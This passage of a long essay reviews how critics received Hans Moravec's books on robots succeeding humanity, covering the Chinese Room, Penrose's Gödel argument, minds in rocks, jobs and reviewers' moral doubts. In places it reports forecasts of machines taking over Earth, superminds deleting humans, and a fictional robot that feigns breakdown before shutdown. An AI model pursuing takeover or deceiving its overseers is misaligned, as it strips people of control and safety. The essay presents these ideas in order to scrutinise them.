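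He was right. Machines' abilities have improved so unevenly since then that machines and people may never be equal at any one time. This is little comfort to anyone worried about succession, because a machine that matched us at the last skill at which people were better would already be far ahead at most of the others.

Another of Penrose's objections is more relevant to consciousness. Moravec had written that the sensory and motor parts of the brain might do a million times as much effective computing as the conscious part. Penrose asked how strong AI could explain why that small part is conscious when the rest is not. If Moravec's estimate is even roughly right, consciousness can't be a matter of having enough computing power. It must depend on the kind of computing the brain does, but the calculation behind Moravec's dates measures only the amount.

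Penrose's main complaint was that the book didn't separate established science from wild speculation. He called Moravec's idea of resurrecting the dead by running physics backwards "a total misconception". In other passages, creatures inside a simple computer game become aware of their programmer and try to escape into our world, and a machine made from the matter of a collapsed star has 10³⁰ times the power of a human mind. Penrose liked science fiction and would not have objected to these passages if Moravec had labelled them as science fiction.

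The complaint is fair, though less so for the central forecast, because Moravec explained how he reached it. Penrose himself thought the forecast "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one" for someone who accepted strong AI. He also praised Moravec's descriptions of real robots and of the headsets now sold for virtual reality. But he was alarmed that Moravec so calmly expected computer viruses to evolve beyond human control.

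### The Chinese Room

Searle introduced his best-known argument in 1980. In the version described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle imagines himself shut in a room while people outside push notes in Chinese under the door. He knows no Chinese, but he follows by hand a computer program that tells him which characters to send back. His replies are so good that the people outside think a Chinese speaker wrote them. Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program, but he doesn't understand the notes or his replies. He concludes that a computer doesn't understand Chinese merely by running the program either.

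McGinn used the argument in *The New York Times Book Review* of 3 January 1999, where he reviewed *Robot* along with Kurzweil's book and one by Neil Gershenfeld of MIT. According to Moravec's letter of reply, McGinn called the argument "devastating". Tech Monitor reports two more of his criticisms. He thought all three books relied too heavily on the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. He considered this a form of behaviourism, the doctrine that psychology should study only behaviour. He also objected that the writers assumed engineers could build a conscious machine, although nobody knows how the brain produces consciousness.

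The last criticism is the most modest and, I think, the strongest. Even if machines can be conscious, Moravec had no right to assume they would be. The assumption matters a great deal because nobody could undo the succession if the machines turned out to feel nothing.

### Fifty thousand years for one second

Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, replied that the Chinese Room seems convincing only because people picture it on the wrong scale. A person working by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce each second of really intelligent conversation. He argued that the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper, so it doesn't matter that the person, a cog in this vast paper machine, has none.

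Moravec's own figures suggest an even longer wait. By his 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power, a person carrying out one instruction a second, without sleep, would need more than three million years to do what the brain does in one second. In 50,000 years they would finish about a sixtieth of that, so Moravec may have assumed that conversation needs only a small part of the brain.

Today's programs would make the work quicker. A person doing one operation a second could run a language model with ten billion adjustable numbers and produce a word in about 630 years, or a second of ordinary speech in about 1,600. Those times are still far too long for us to picture, so Moravec's point about scale still holds.

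Moravec's point undermines the intuition behind the Chinese Room but doesn't show that the paper machine understands anything. Searle's standard answer to such replies was to imagine the man memorising all the rules and notes, so that the whole system was inside him. Searle said the man would still understand no Chinese. Moravec's numbers weaken this answer too, because someone who had memorised billions of notes and worked on them for millennia would be so unlike us that we can't confidently say what would be going on in his head.

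Searle had a better argument in his review of Kurzweil. A perfect computer simulation of the stomach doesn't digest pizza, so he saw no reason why a simulation of the brain should produce consciousness. But a simulation of someone doing addition does add, so the argument depends on whether minds are more like digestion or addition. Understanding chess or Chinese could well be like addition, since it seems to consist largely in getting things right for the right reasons. It is much less obvious that feeling pain is like addition. This is awkward for Moravec, because whether the successors can suffer or enjoy themselves probably matters more to their value than whether they understand Chinese.

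Searle was also too confident. He admitted that he couldn't prove that a computer, or even his chair, was not conscious, but he thought neurobiology ruled it out for both. Yet in a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books he had described the brain processes that cause consciousness as "still largely unknown". If scientists don't know what those processes are, they can't be sure that a computer lacks the features that matter. McGinn's point about our ignorance counts against Searle's certainty as well as Moravec's.

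### A sentence Penrose can't believe

Moravec also replied to Penrose, in a letter that a library association published in 1992 (Moravec (1992), in *Letter from Moravec to Penrose*) and in a review of Penrose's second book on the subject, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The book's main argument uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Applied to a robot that checks mathematical proofs, it goes roughly like this:

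1. Suppose the robot follows a fixed procedure and never makes a mistake.
2. A mathematician who knew the procedure could construct a statement that amounts to "This procedure cannot certify this statement."
3. If the robot certified the statement, the statement would be false and the robot would have made a mistake. So the robot never certifies it.
4. That is exactly what the statement says, so it is true, and a human can see that it is true.
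5. Human understanding therefore goes beyond what the robot can do.

Penrose presented his defence of human superiority as a conversation in which a robot becomes unhinged and its human maker shuts it down. Moravec continued the scene in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995). In his version, the robot was only pretending, and Penrose is now busy with a 25,000-page rebuttal. The robots keep him alive out of fondness, because his failed defence persuaded everyone that the machines were coming.

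In the dialogue, the robot says that it too can see that the statement is true, by using a different procedure from the one the statement mentions. Penrose answers that the robot's own procedure must also have a blind spot. The robot replies that people have blind spots too, and gives an example: "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Everyone else can see that Penrose would be mistaken to believe it, but Penrose can't accept this without making that mistake.

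The fictional Penrose complains that this is the liar paradox, and he has a point. If believing the sentence would be a mistake, then what it says is true, and believing a truth isn't a mistake. But Moravec could have used a sentence without this problem, such as "Penrose will never believe this sentence." If Penrose came to believe it, he would be wrong. If he never does, it is true, and everyone else can say so without error. This limitation doesn't make Penrose less intelligent than his neighbours, so a similar one needn't make a robot less intelligent than people.

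In his best reply, Moravec rejected step 1 because a reasoner can be useful without being free of mistakes. He returned to the example of Gelernter's geometry program. Rounding errors sometimes made equal lines in its test diagrams come out unequal, contradicting the program's logic, but the diagrams still made the program much better at proving theorems. Human mathematicians make mistakes too. Without step 1 the rest of the argument fails, since a robot that sometimes errs might certify the statement and be wrong.

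Moravec won the argument about intelligence, but the value of succession depends on whether machines can feel. Gödel's theorem concerns what a procedure can prove, and a machine could prove every theorem in Penrose's books without feeling anything.

### Minds in rocks

Moravec (1999) gave his own account of experience in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*. He started from the way programmers treat a computer's memory. The same pattern of bits can stand for a number, text, the humidity in a weather simulation or a robot's belief, depending on how someone interprets it. In the same way, observers can treat a machine that converses insightfully as having thoughts and feelings.

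Searle objected that such meanings exist only for the observer, whereas a person's pain exists whatever anyone else thinks. Moravec replied that one of the abilities we attribute to people is the ability to attribute things. A machine with that ability could attribute feelings and consciousness to *itself*, and so have an inner life that didn't depend on outside observers. This would also answer Penrose's question about the conscious millionth of the brain, which might be the part that describes the rest.

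On Moravec's view, however, an observer still has to interpret some of the machine's activity as "attributing feelings to itself". If outside interpretation can't create a real inner life, it can't create real self-attribution either, and if it can create an inner life, self-attribution adds nothing.

Moravec tried another approach in *Existence as Ascription*, where he imagined a conscious AI living in a virtual world, all inside one computer. From outside, the computer is a simple device stepping through a series of states. An interpretation connects those states to a mind that, from inside, experiences its own existence. Moravec thought this example was nearly free of hidden assumptions about minds, but it starts by calling the AI conscious, which is what Searle disputes.

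The philosopher Hilary Putnam noticed that if the right interpretation is enough for a mind, then an ordinary rock should have one too, under some extremely complicated interpretation of its jostling particles. Putnam found this impossible to believe and gave up the approach, but Moravec accepted the conclusion. He argued that an idea isn't false just because it is counterintuitive, and that minds in rocks don't affect us because their interpretations are too complicated for us to use. He explored the consequences in the last chapter of *Robot*, which McGinn found "bizarre and incomprehensible". In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, Moravec (1998) also suggested that our descendants might leave what we call reality for "arbitrarily strange worlds".

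The idea that rocks contain minds undermines the case for succession. If every rock contains every mind that some interpretation can find there, then the happy humans and brilliant robots of the future already exist. Neither building robots nor wiping out humanity would change which minds exist. Nobody would need to fear that consciousness will end with us, but there would also be no reason to build mind children for their own sake.

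Moravec could reply that only the minds we can reach matter, but a prisoner in a sealed cell suffers even if nobody can reach him. This reply would also make a robot's worth depend on who is looking at it. An owner who found it convenient to read its pain signals as mere numbers would be no more mistaken than a visitor who read them as pain.

A better solution is to count only interpretations that leave some of the computing to the object being interpreted. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* argues that thought experiments like Putnam's fail on grounds of computational complexity, the study of how much work a computation takes. To find a game of chess in a rock, someone has to work out the game first and then match each move to a state of the rock, so the rock contributes nothing. A chess computer produces moves that the reader didn't already know, and the reader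 needs only a short key to read them.

By this standard, robots could matter while rocks don't, and Moravec would have had a stronger argument if he had adopted it. It shows that a robot really runs its program and a rock doesn't. But Searle never disputed that computers run programs, and his objection that running one isn't enough to feel anything would still stand.

### Now that machines can talk

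Advances in AI have not settled the matter. In June 2026, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang published the essay "No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious" in *The Atlantic*. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posted a chatbot's summary of it in *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*. According to the summary, Chiang argues that fluent conversation is no evidence of feeling, and that people confuse a simulation with the thing it simulates. Searle had made both points about Kurzweil's machines in 1999.

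Language models have made conversation weaker evidence of consciousness than it was when Moravec wrote. They learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so they could talk convincingly about feelings whether or not they had any. Developers can also train a model to say that it is conscious or to deny it. A machine's description of itself may therefore reflect only its training, which makes Moravec's idea of self-attribution hard to use as a test.

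Lovejoy suggested a better kind of evidence in 1990. We believe that other people are conscious partly because of how they behave, but also because they are built like us. He thought that an artificial brain that behaved like a natural one, by the same mechanisms, would almost certainly be conscious too. Moravec's robots would do poorly on this test, because he planned to copy what groups of neurons achieve but not what happens inside them. If consciousness depends on what he left out, his robots could do everything he promised without being conscious.

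## How did reviewers judge the two books?

Most reviewers liked both books, and few disputed the forecast. In a rough tally of thirteen reviews, two of *Mind Children* and eleven of *Robot*, two reviewers doubted that machines would develop as Moravec predicted. Three others doubted that people should want this, and one of them also asked whether the machines would keep anything human. The remaining eight raised none of these objections. The tally excludes Penrose and McGinn, whose main objections concerned consciousness.

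The sample may be biased towards praise, because Moravec collected most of these reviews on his own web pages. His list for the second book, *Book Reviews of Robot*, has eighteen entries, including McGinn's critical review. *Book Reviews of Mind Children* has only three, from *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and *The New Yorker*, and omits Penrose's long attack.

### A party next door

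Reviewers mostly praised the range of Moravec's ideas. In his report to Harvard University Press at the end of 1986, McCarthy recommended publication mainly because the manuscript had many ideas that readers would find interesting. He expected most readers to find some of the ideas convincing and others not, as he had. Leithauser called *Mind Children* "a tonic book". In a jacket quotation reproduced by the bookseller Fishpond, the *Guardian*'s reviewer called the book an intellectual party that nobody should spoil, "no matter how much it may disturb the neighbours".

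The friendly reception is weak evidence that reviewers expected the forecast to come true. A reviewer can find a book stimulating without agreeing with it, and McCarthy recommended this one without believing all of it.

Reviewers disagreed about what Moravec was forecasting. In September 1988, Kirkus Reviews (1988) said that "the robots won't take over" and that Moravec preferred symbiosis between people and machines. Five weeks later, Perrin's *Washington Post* review, *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better* (1988), said that robots would take over first the Earth and then the universe. Moravec had encouraged both readings by describing the machines sometimes as successors and sometimes as humanity transformed. Ten years later, Kirkus Reviews (1998) instead said in its review of *Robot* that the machines would eventually replace us entirely and that Moravec saw no problem with that.

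### Two books in one

McCarthy mainly criticized Moravec for not sufficiently admitting to wishful thinking, particularly about how engineers would build "nanocomputers", computers with extremely small parts. He also wanted fuller references and listed technical mistakes. For instance, Moravec had written that the work of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers grows as *n*³, but a known method reduces the growth to about *n*^2.8. McCarthy thought such mistakes did not affect the main argument but would irritate people.

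*Byte* magazine said the finished book had "the accuracy of a college text", so Moravec may have corrected many of the details. But he evidently didn't do enough about the wishful thinking, because Penrose complained in 1990 that the book failed to separate established science from speculation.

Reviewers saw the same problem in *Robot*. Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, a review for the academic magazine *Lingua Franca*, wrote that Moravec had produced two books under one cover: a sober account of robotics and a "lotus-eating exercise" in futurology and metaphysics that sometimes made his flesh creep. Case (2000) reacted similarly in *Progress in Robotics*, published in the mathematicians' newspaper *SIAM News*. He enjoyed the passages about exotic materials, including a hypothetical substance a trillion times as dense as ordinary matter, but found it hard to see what some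 of this had to do with robots.

The two halves deserve different amounts of trust, but the speculative half seems more credible when paired with the other. Leithauser wrote that he felt he had to treat "even the most outlandish" of the later predictions with respect because Moravec had been so convincing about the difficulty of making a robot move.

### Trusting the engineer

By 1999 several reviewers were citing Moravec's experience as a reason to believe him. Killheffer (1999) wrote in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* that the predictions were much easier to accept as technically feasible when they came from someone who had spent his career on machine vision and navigation. In *Download Robot*, published in the *New York Press*, Walker (1999) went through Moravec's projects since 1977 and concluded that if anyone was qualified to predict the future of robotics, he was.

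A favourite example among reviewers was a 1995 drive from Washington to San Diego, in which a Carnegie Mellon computer controlled a van for more than 98% of the way. Killheffer, Case and Kirkus Reviews all mentioned it, as did the Canadian writer Dewdney (1999) in *We, robots?*, a review for *The Globe and Mail*. All four gave the computer's share of the driving, but none mentioned that the computer only steered, while people worked the accelerator and brake. A person also steered for the remaining 2% or so, which was some 80 kilometres of a trip of about 4,500.

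Moravec's experience is a good reason to listen to him about robot navigation. It is very weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would look after its ancestors, which was the more important prediction, and it did not make him reliable about when universal robots would arrive.

Reviewers also gave Moravec credit for his earlier predictions. Walker agreed with him that the near-term forecasts in *Mind Children* had held up well. *Redundancy Has Its Virtues* (Platt, 1998), in *Wired*, used a weaker standard. Platt wrote that some readers had found the first book far-fetched or repugnant, but that its ideas were "beginning to seem commonplace", and he took this as a measure of Moravec's ability as a futurist. Ideas can become familiar just because people keep repeating them, and Platt had helped to spread these with his 1995 interview.

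### Is there a market for a mechanical person?

Only Holt and Case disputed the forecast. Holt had "the gravest doubts" about the four generations of robots. He expected the shortage of computing power to be temporary but thought software was a harder obstacle, because even trivial everyday inferences can draw on almost anything people know.

Holt supported this with the field's record of exaggeration. His examples included the three-to-eight-year forecast in *Life*, which he attributed to Minsky without mentioning the denial. He was right that AI researchers had often promised too much, but this was a poor example.

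Holt's third objection was economic. He asked what profit there could be in a robot that does everything a human can, when unskilled labour already produces humans cheaply. The joke overlooks wages, which employers must pay however cheaply humans are produced. Moravec's forecast depended on a machine brain eventually costing less than those wages.

Rob Kling, who organised a symposium on the new books at Indiana University in March 1999, had a better economic objection. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, he asked whether superintelligent machines grow by themselves or whether companies have to build them. He pointed out that industry wanted machines for specific, limited tasks. That has held for robots, since nearly all household robots still do one job, but not for software. Companies have spent enormous sums on language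 models because one model can do many kinds of work.

Case thought little in the history of AI supported Moravec's thesis, though he found the defence of it worth considering. Moravec had observed that long-range technical forecasts usually turn out too cautious. Case suspected that Moravec had avoided that mistake "with room to spare".

Perrin had tried to answer such doubts in advance. Computers had become a million times more powerful in forty years while people had stayed the same, and he thought it would be harder to be sceptical after the next millionfold increase. At the same rate, that increase would be complete in about 2028. He also relied on Frederik Schodt's *Inside the Robot Kingdom*, a book about Japanese industry that he reviewed alongside Moravec's. It described factories that ran at night without staff and a building robot that did the work of three plasterers. But each of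 these machines did one task in a prepared setting, while Moravec's forecast depended on robots that could do many tasks in ordinary homes.

Easton (1999), writing in *The Reference Library* in *Analog*, thought it was as unreasonable to rule out such large advances as to predict them confidently, but he sided with Moravec. Moravec's position, however, was bolder than a sceptic's needed to be, because he had given dates, and a sceptic could doubt those without claiming that intelligent machines were impossible.

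### Two exits from the workforce

Case doubted the long-range forecast but thought the warning about jobs alone made *Robot* worth reading. He expected that well within forty years most human workers would be unemployable at any wage, and he considered Moravec one of the very few people who had foreseen this.

Case disagreed with Moravec about how robots would displace workers. Moravec pictured the workforce as a triangle, with many low-skilled jobs at the bottom and a few elite ones at the top. Robots would enter at the bottom and push people upwards until there were no jobs left for them at the tip. Case replied that computers and machine tools were actually taking work from the middle, from managers and skilled production workers. The jobs left for people were either too complex or sensitive for a machine or not worth building a machine to do. As machines improved, they would therefore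 push people out of work at both the top and the bottom. Economists later found the same loss of middle-ranking jobs in many rich countries and called it job polarisation.

Case also thought robots would destroy the value of cheap labour, the only advantage many poor countries had, and bring factories back to the rich markets they served. This is a problem for Moravec's plan for a pension from birth, because a government can tax only companies within its reach, and a poor country that had lost its factories might have hardly any robot companies to tax.

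Reviewers disagreed about whether capitalism survives in Moravec's future. According to Dewdney, Moravec predicted that it would end within a century, because companies that pay their owners would lose to companies that keep the money. Killheffer complained that Moravec assumed American capitalism would last forever, so that even his superintelligent machines behaved like corporations. Each was partly right, because in Moravec's future the owners disappear but the competition continues. The competition is the greater danger to the people left on Earth, because it drives the machines in space to expand.

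Dewdney briefly worried that the taxes and rules in *Robot* meant Moravec, a libertarian, had become an authoritarian. He was relieved to find that the rules were meant to get superintelligences off the Earth, so they could compete and absorb one another freely in space. In Moravec's forecast, though, that freedom eventually allows machines to take the planet.

### Why would we want it?

Three reviewers, Killheffer, Leithauser and Walker, questioned whether it was desirable for robots to succeed humanity. Killheffer had expected to love Moravec's book. He had always championed AI and had cheered for Deep Blue against Kasparov. He partly agreed with Moravec in principle, but he felt a powerful resistance to a future in which humans never spread to the stars.

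Killheffer admitted he wasn't sure whether this was just nostalgia, but he leaned towards thinking that no species should accept extinction without a fight. That is more a conviction than an argument, because a species' wish to survive doesn't show that its survival would be best. But he also noticed that Moravec had left out a step. Even if engineers can build such machines, people still have to choose to build them, and they might refuse or find ways to keep control. Killheffer suggested that *Robot* itself might "plant the seeds of mistrust".

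Killheffer drew the contrast from Arthur C. Clarke, whose collected essays he reviewed alongside *Robot*. Clarke wrote that science and technology determine which futures are possible, while human wisdom must decide which are desirable. But Killheffer acknowledged that Clarke had accepted a machine takeover as calmly as Moravec did, in a 1962 essay that asked why our species should expect to be immortal when no individual is.

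Killheffer's unease also counts against Easton's explanation of why the books upset people. Easton thought science fiction readers found Moravec's ideas enchanting because they had met many of them before, while other readers found them terrifying. Killheffer reviewed science fiction and knew the ideas well, but they still disturbed him. He said science fiction writers who imagined similar futures almost always sided with humans who fought to survive.

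Ten years earlier, Leithauser had made a different criticism. He thought Moravec skimmed over the "darker psychological and moral implications" of his vision. Moravec treated a robot's "pain" as if it were ordinary pain, and this was part of a larger omission. Leithauser wrote that the book hardly acknowledged the dispute over whether machines could duplicate everything people do, or the anger and foreboding it aroused.

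His main worry was that people who became immortal might no longer be human, because mortality shapes human life so thoroughly. He also thought much of the art we admire would suffer, because people from distant times and places understand one another partly through their shared helplessness before death. One of his examples was *Gilgamesh*, the story of a king who searches for immortality and fails, which an immortal reader would presumably understand very differently.

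The point about art is only partly convincing. Modern readers enjoy Greek tragedy without believing in the Greek gods, and someone who never aged could still lose friends to accidents. Leithauser was also thinking mainly of people who move their minds into machines. His argument gives them a reason to hesitate, but it leaves open what robots that had never been human would care about.

### Emptying the trash

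Only Walker asked whether the machines would keep anything human, though Moravec's case for calling them our heirs depended heavily on their doing so. In *Robot*, he suggested that people might live on as simulations, like "valued houseguests" in the minds of their descendants. Walker asked why a mind that roamed the universe would need the specks of data in a human head. She expected the superminds to delete us, as a home computer empties its trash. She wrote that she had consulted "neither amoeba nor chimp" for her article and felt she owed the amoeba nothing, although she might be its distant mind child.

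Her comparison leaves out that people would design the first intelligent robots and could try to make them care about us, whereas amoebas didn't design us. Moravec could make this reply, but he also expected the wild machines to keep redesigning themselves until their built-in laws had little effect, so designing the first ones might not help us much for long.

Publishers Weekly (1998) nearly raised the same question. Its short, otherwise enthusiastic notice mentioned that our robotic descendants "may turn away from us in behavior and motive", but treated this as a science-fiction twist.

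In his *Nature* review, *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, the mathematician Casti (1999) repeated the opposite assurance. He quoted Moravec's claim that the machines would "share our goals and values" and explained that we would want them to outdistance us because they would be our heirs. He called the claim startling but did not ask whether it was true.

### From outrage to a trend

The two books provoked different amounts of anger. Moravec recalled in a passage of *Robot*, quoted by Easton, that *Mind Children* had received many nice reviews, but that "an angry few" had used words like "horrific", "nightmare" and "immoral", and that at least one reviewer had been too irate to publish. Penrose was the reviewer who had used "horrific". Perrin guessed that *Mind Children* was the most lurid book Harvard University Press had ever published, but he wasn't angry, and he used the rest of his review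 to urge readers to take it seriously.

The harshest attack came from Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had written ELIZA, the first famous chatbot, and become a prominent critic of AI. In his 1995 interview with Moravec, Platt reported Weizenbaum's complaint that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, but did not give Weizenbaum's reasons. The comparison is unfair to Moravec, who advocated no violence, wanted everyone to have a pension and would have let anyone join the machines. But there is a real worry behind it that people who think superior minds are entitled to inherit the Earth may stop asking what happens to everyone else, and Moravec showed little concern about that.

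Platt also quoted Poovan Murugesan, a reviewer who accused Moravec of "irresponsible optimism". The novelist Vernor Vinge said Moravec went beyond the wildest extremes of other technological optimists, but quickly added that he meant it as a compliment.

None of the eleven reviews of *Robot* contains anything as severe as Weizenbaum's comparison. The difference may partly reflect who the critics were. The harshest known critics of the first book, Penrose and Weizenbaum, were scientists with their own positions to defend, while its ordinary reviewers were mostly friendly. Casti, who reviewed *Robot* in *Nature*, was a scientist too, and he recommended the book while joking that it was a "blueprint" for pushing our species off centre stage.

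Casti and Killheffer, like McGinn, reviewed *Robot* together with Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicted machines with full human mental abilities by 2029. Like Moravec, Kurzweil had practical achievements, including software that reads printed text. Two experienced engineers with similar forecasts were harder to dismiss than one, though their forecasts were hardly independent, since both relied on the same long rise in computing power per dollar. Casti wrote that all the available evidence completely supported Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which holds that such progress keeps speeding up. Within ten years, Moravec's own figures for ordinary laptops showed that progress slowing down.

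Reviewing the books together also blurred the difference between them. Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines through implants, whereas Moravec expected separate robots to outgrow us, though individuals could choose to join them. Casti combined the two by writing that, once people had moved into robots, "we will become our children and live for ever". Like Minsky in his essay, Casti confused having a successor with surviving.

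Killheffer found Moravec's near-term engineering more believable than Kurzweil's, and Moravec's distant future more worrying. He also suspected that Moravec's insistence on machines that could move and handle objects might be "tunnel vision" from a career in robotics. This was a shrewd guess, since language models later advanced without being able to do either.

All of these reviews except Case's had appeared by the time Bill Joy published his warning in April 2000. Joy accepted most of Moravec's forecast but made the moral objection that most reviewers of *Robot* had left out.
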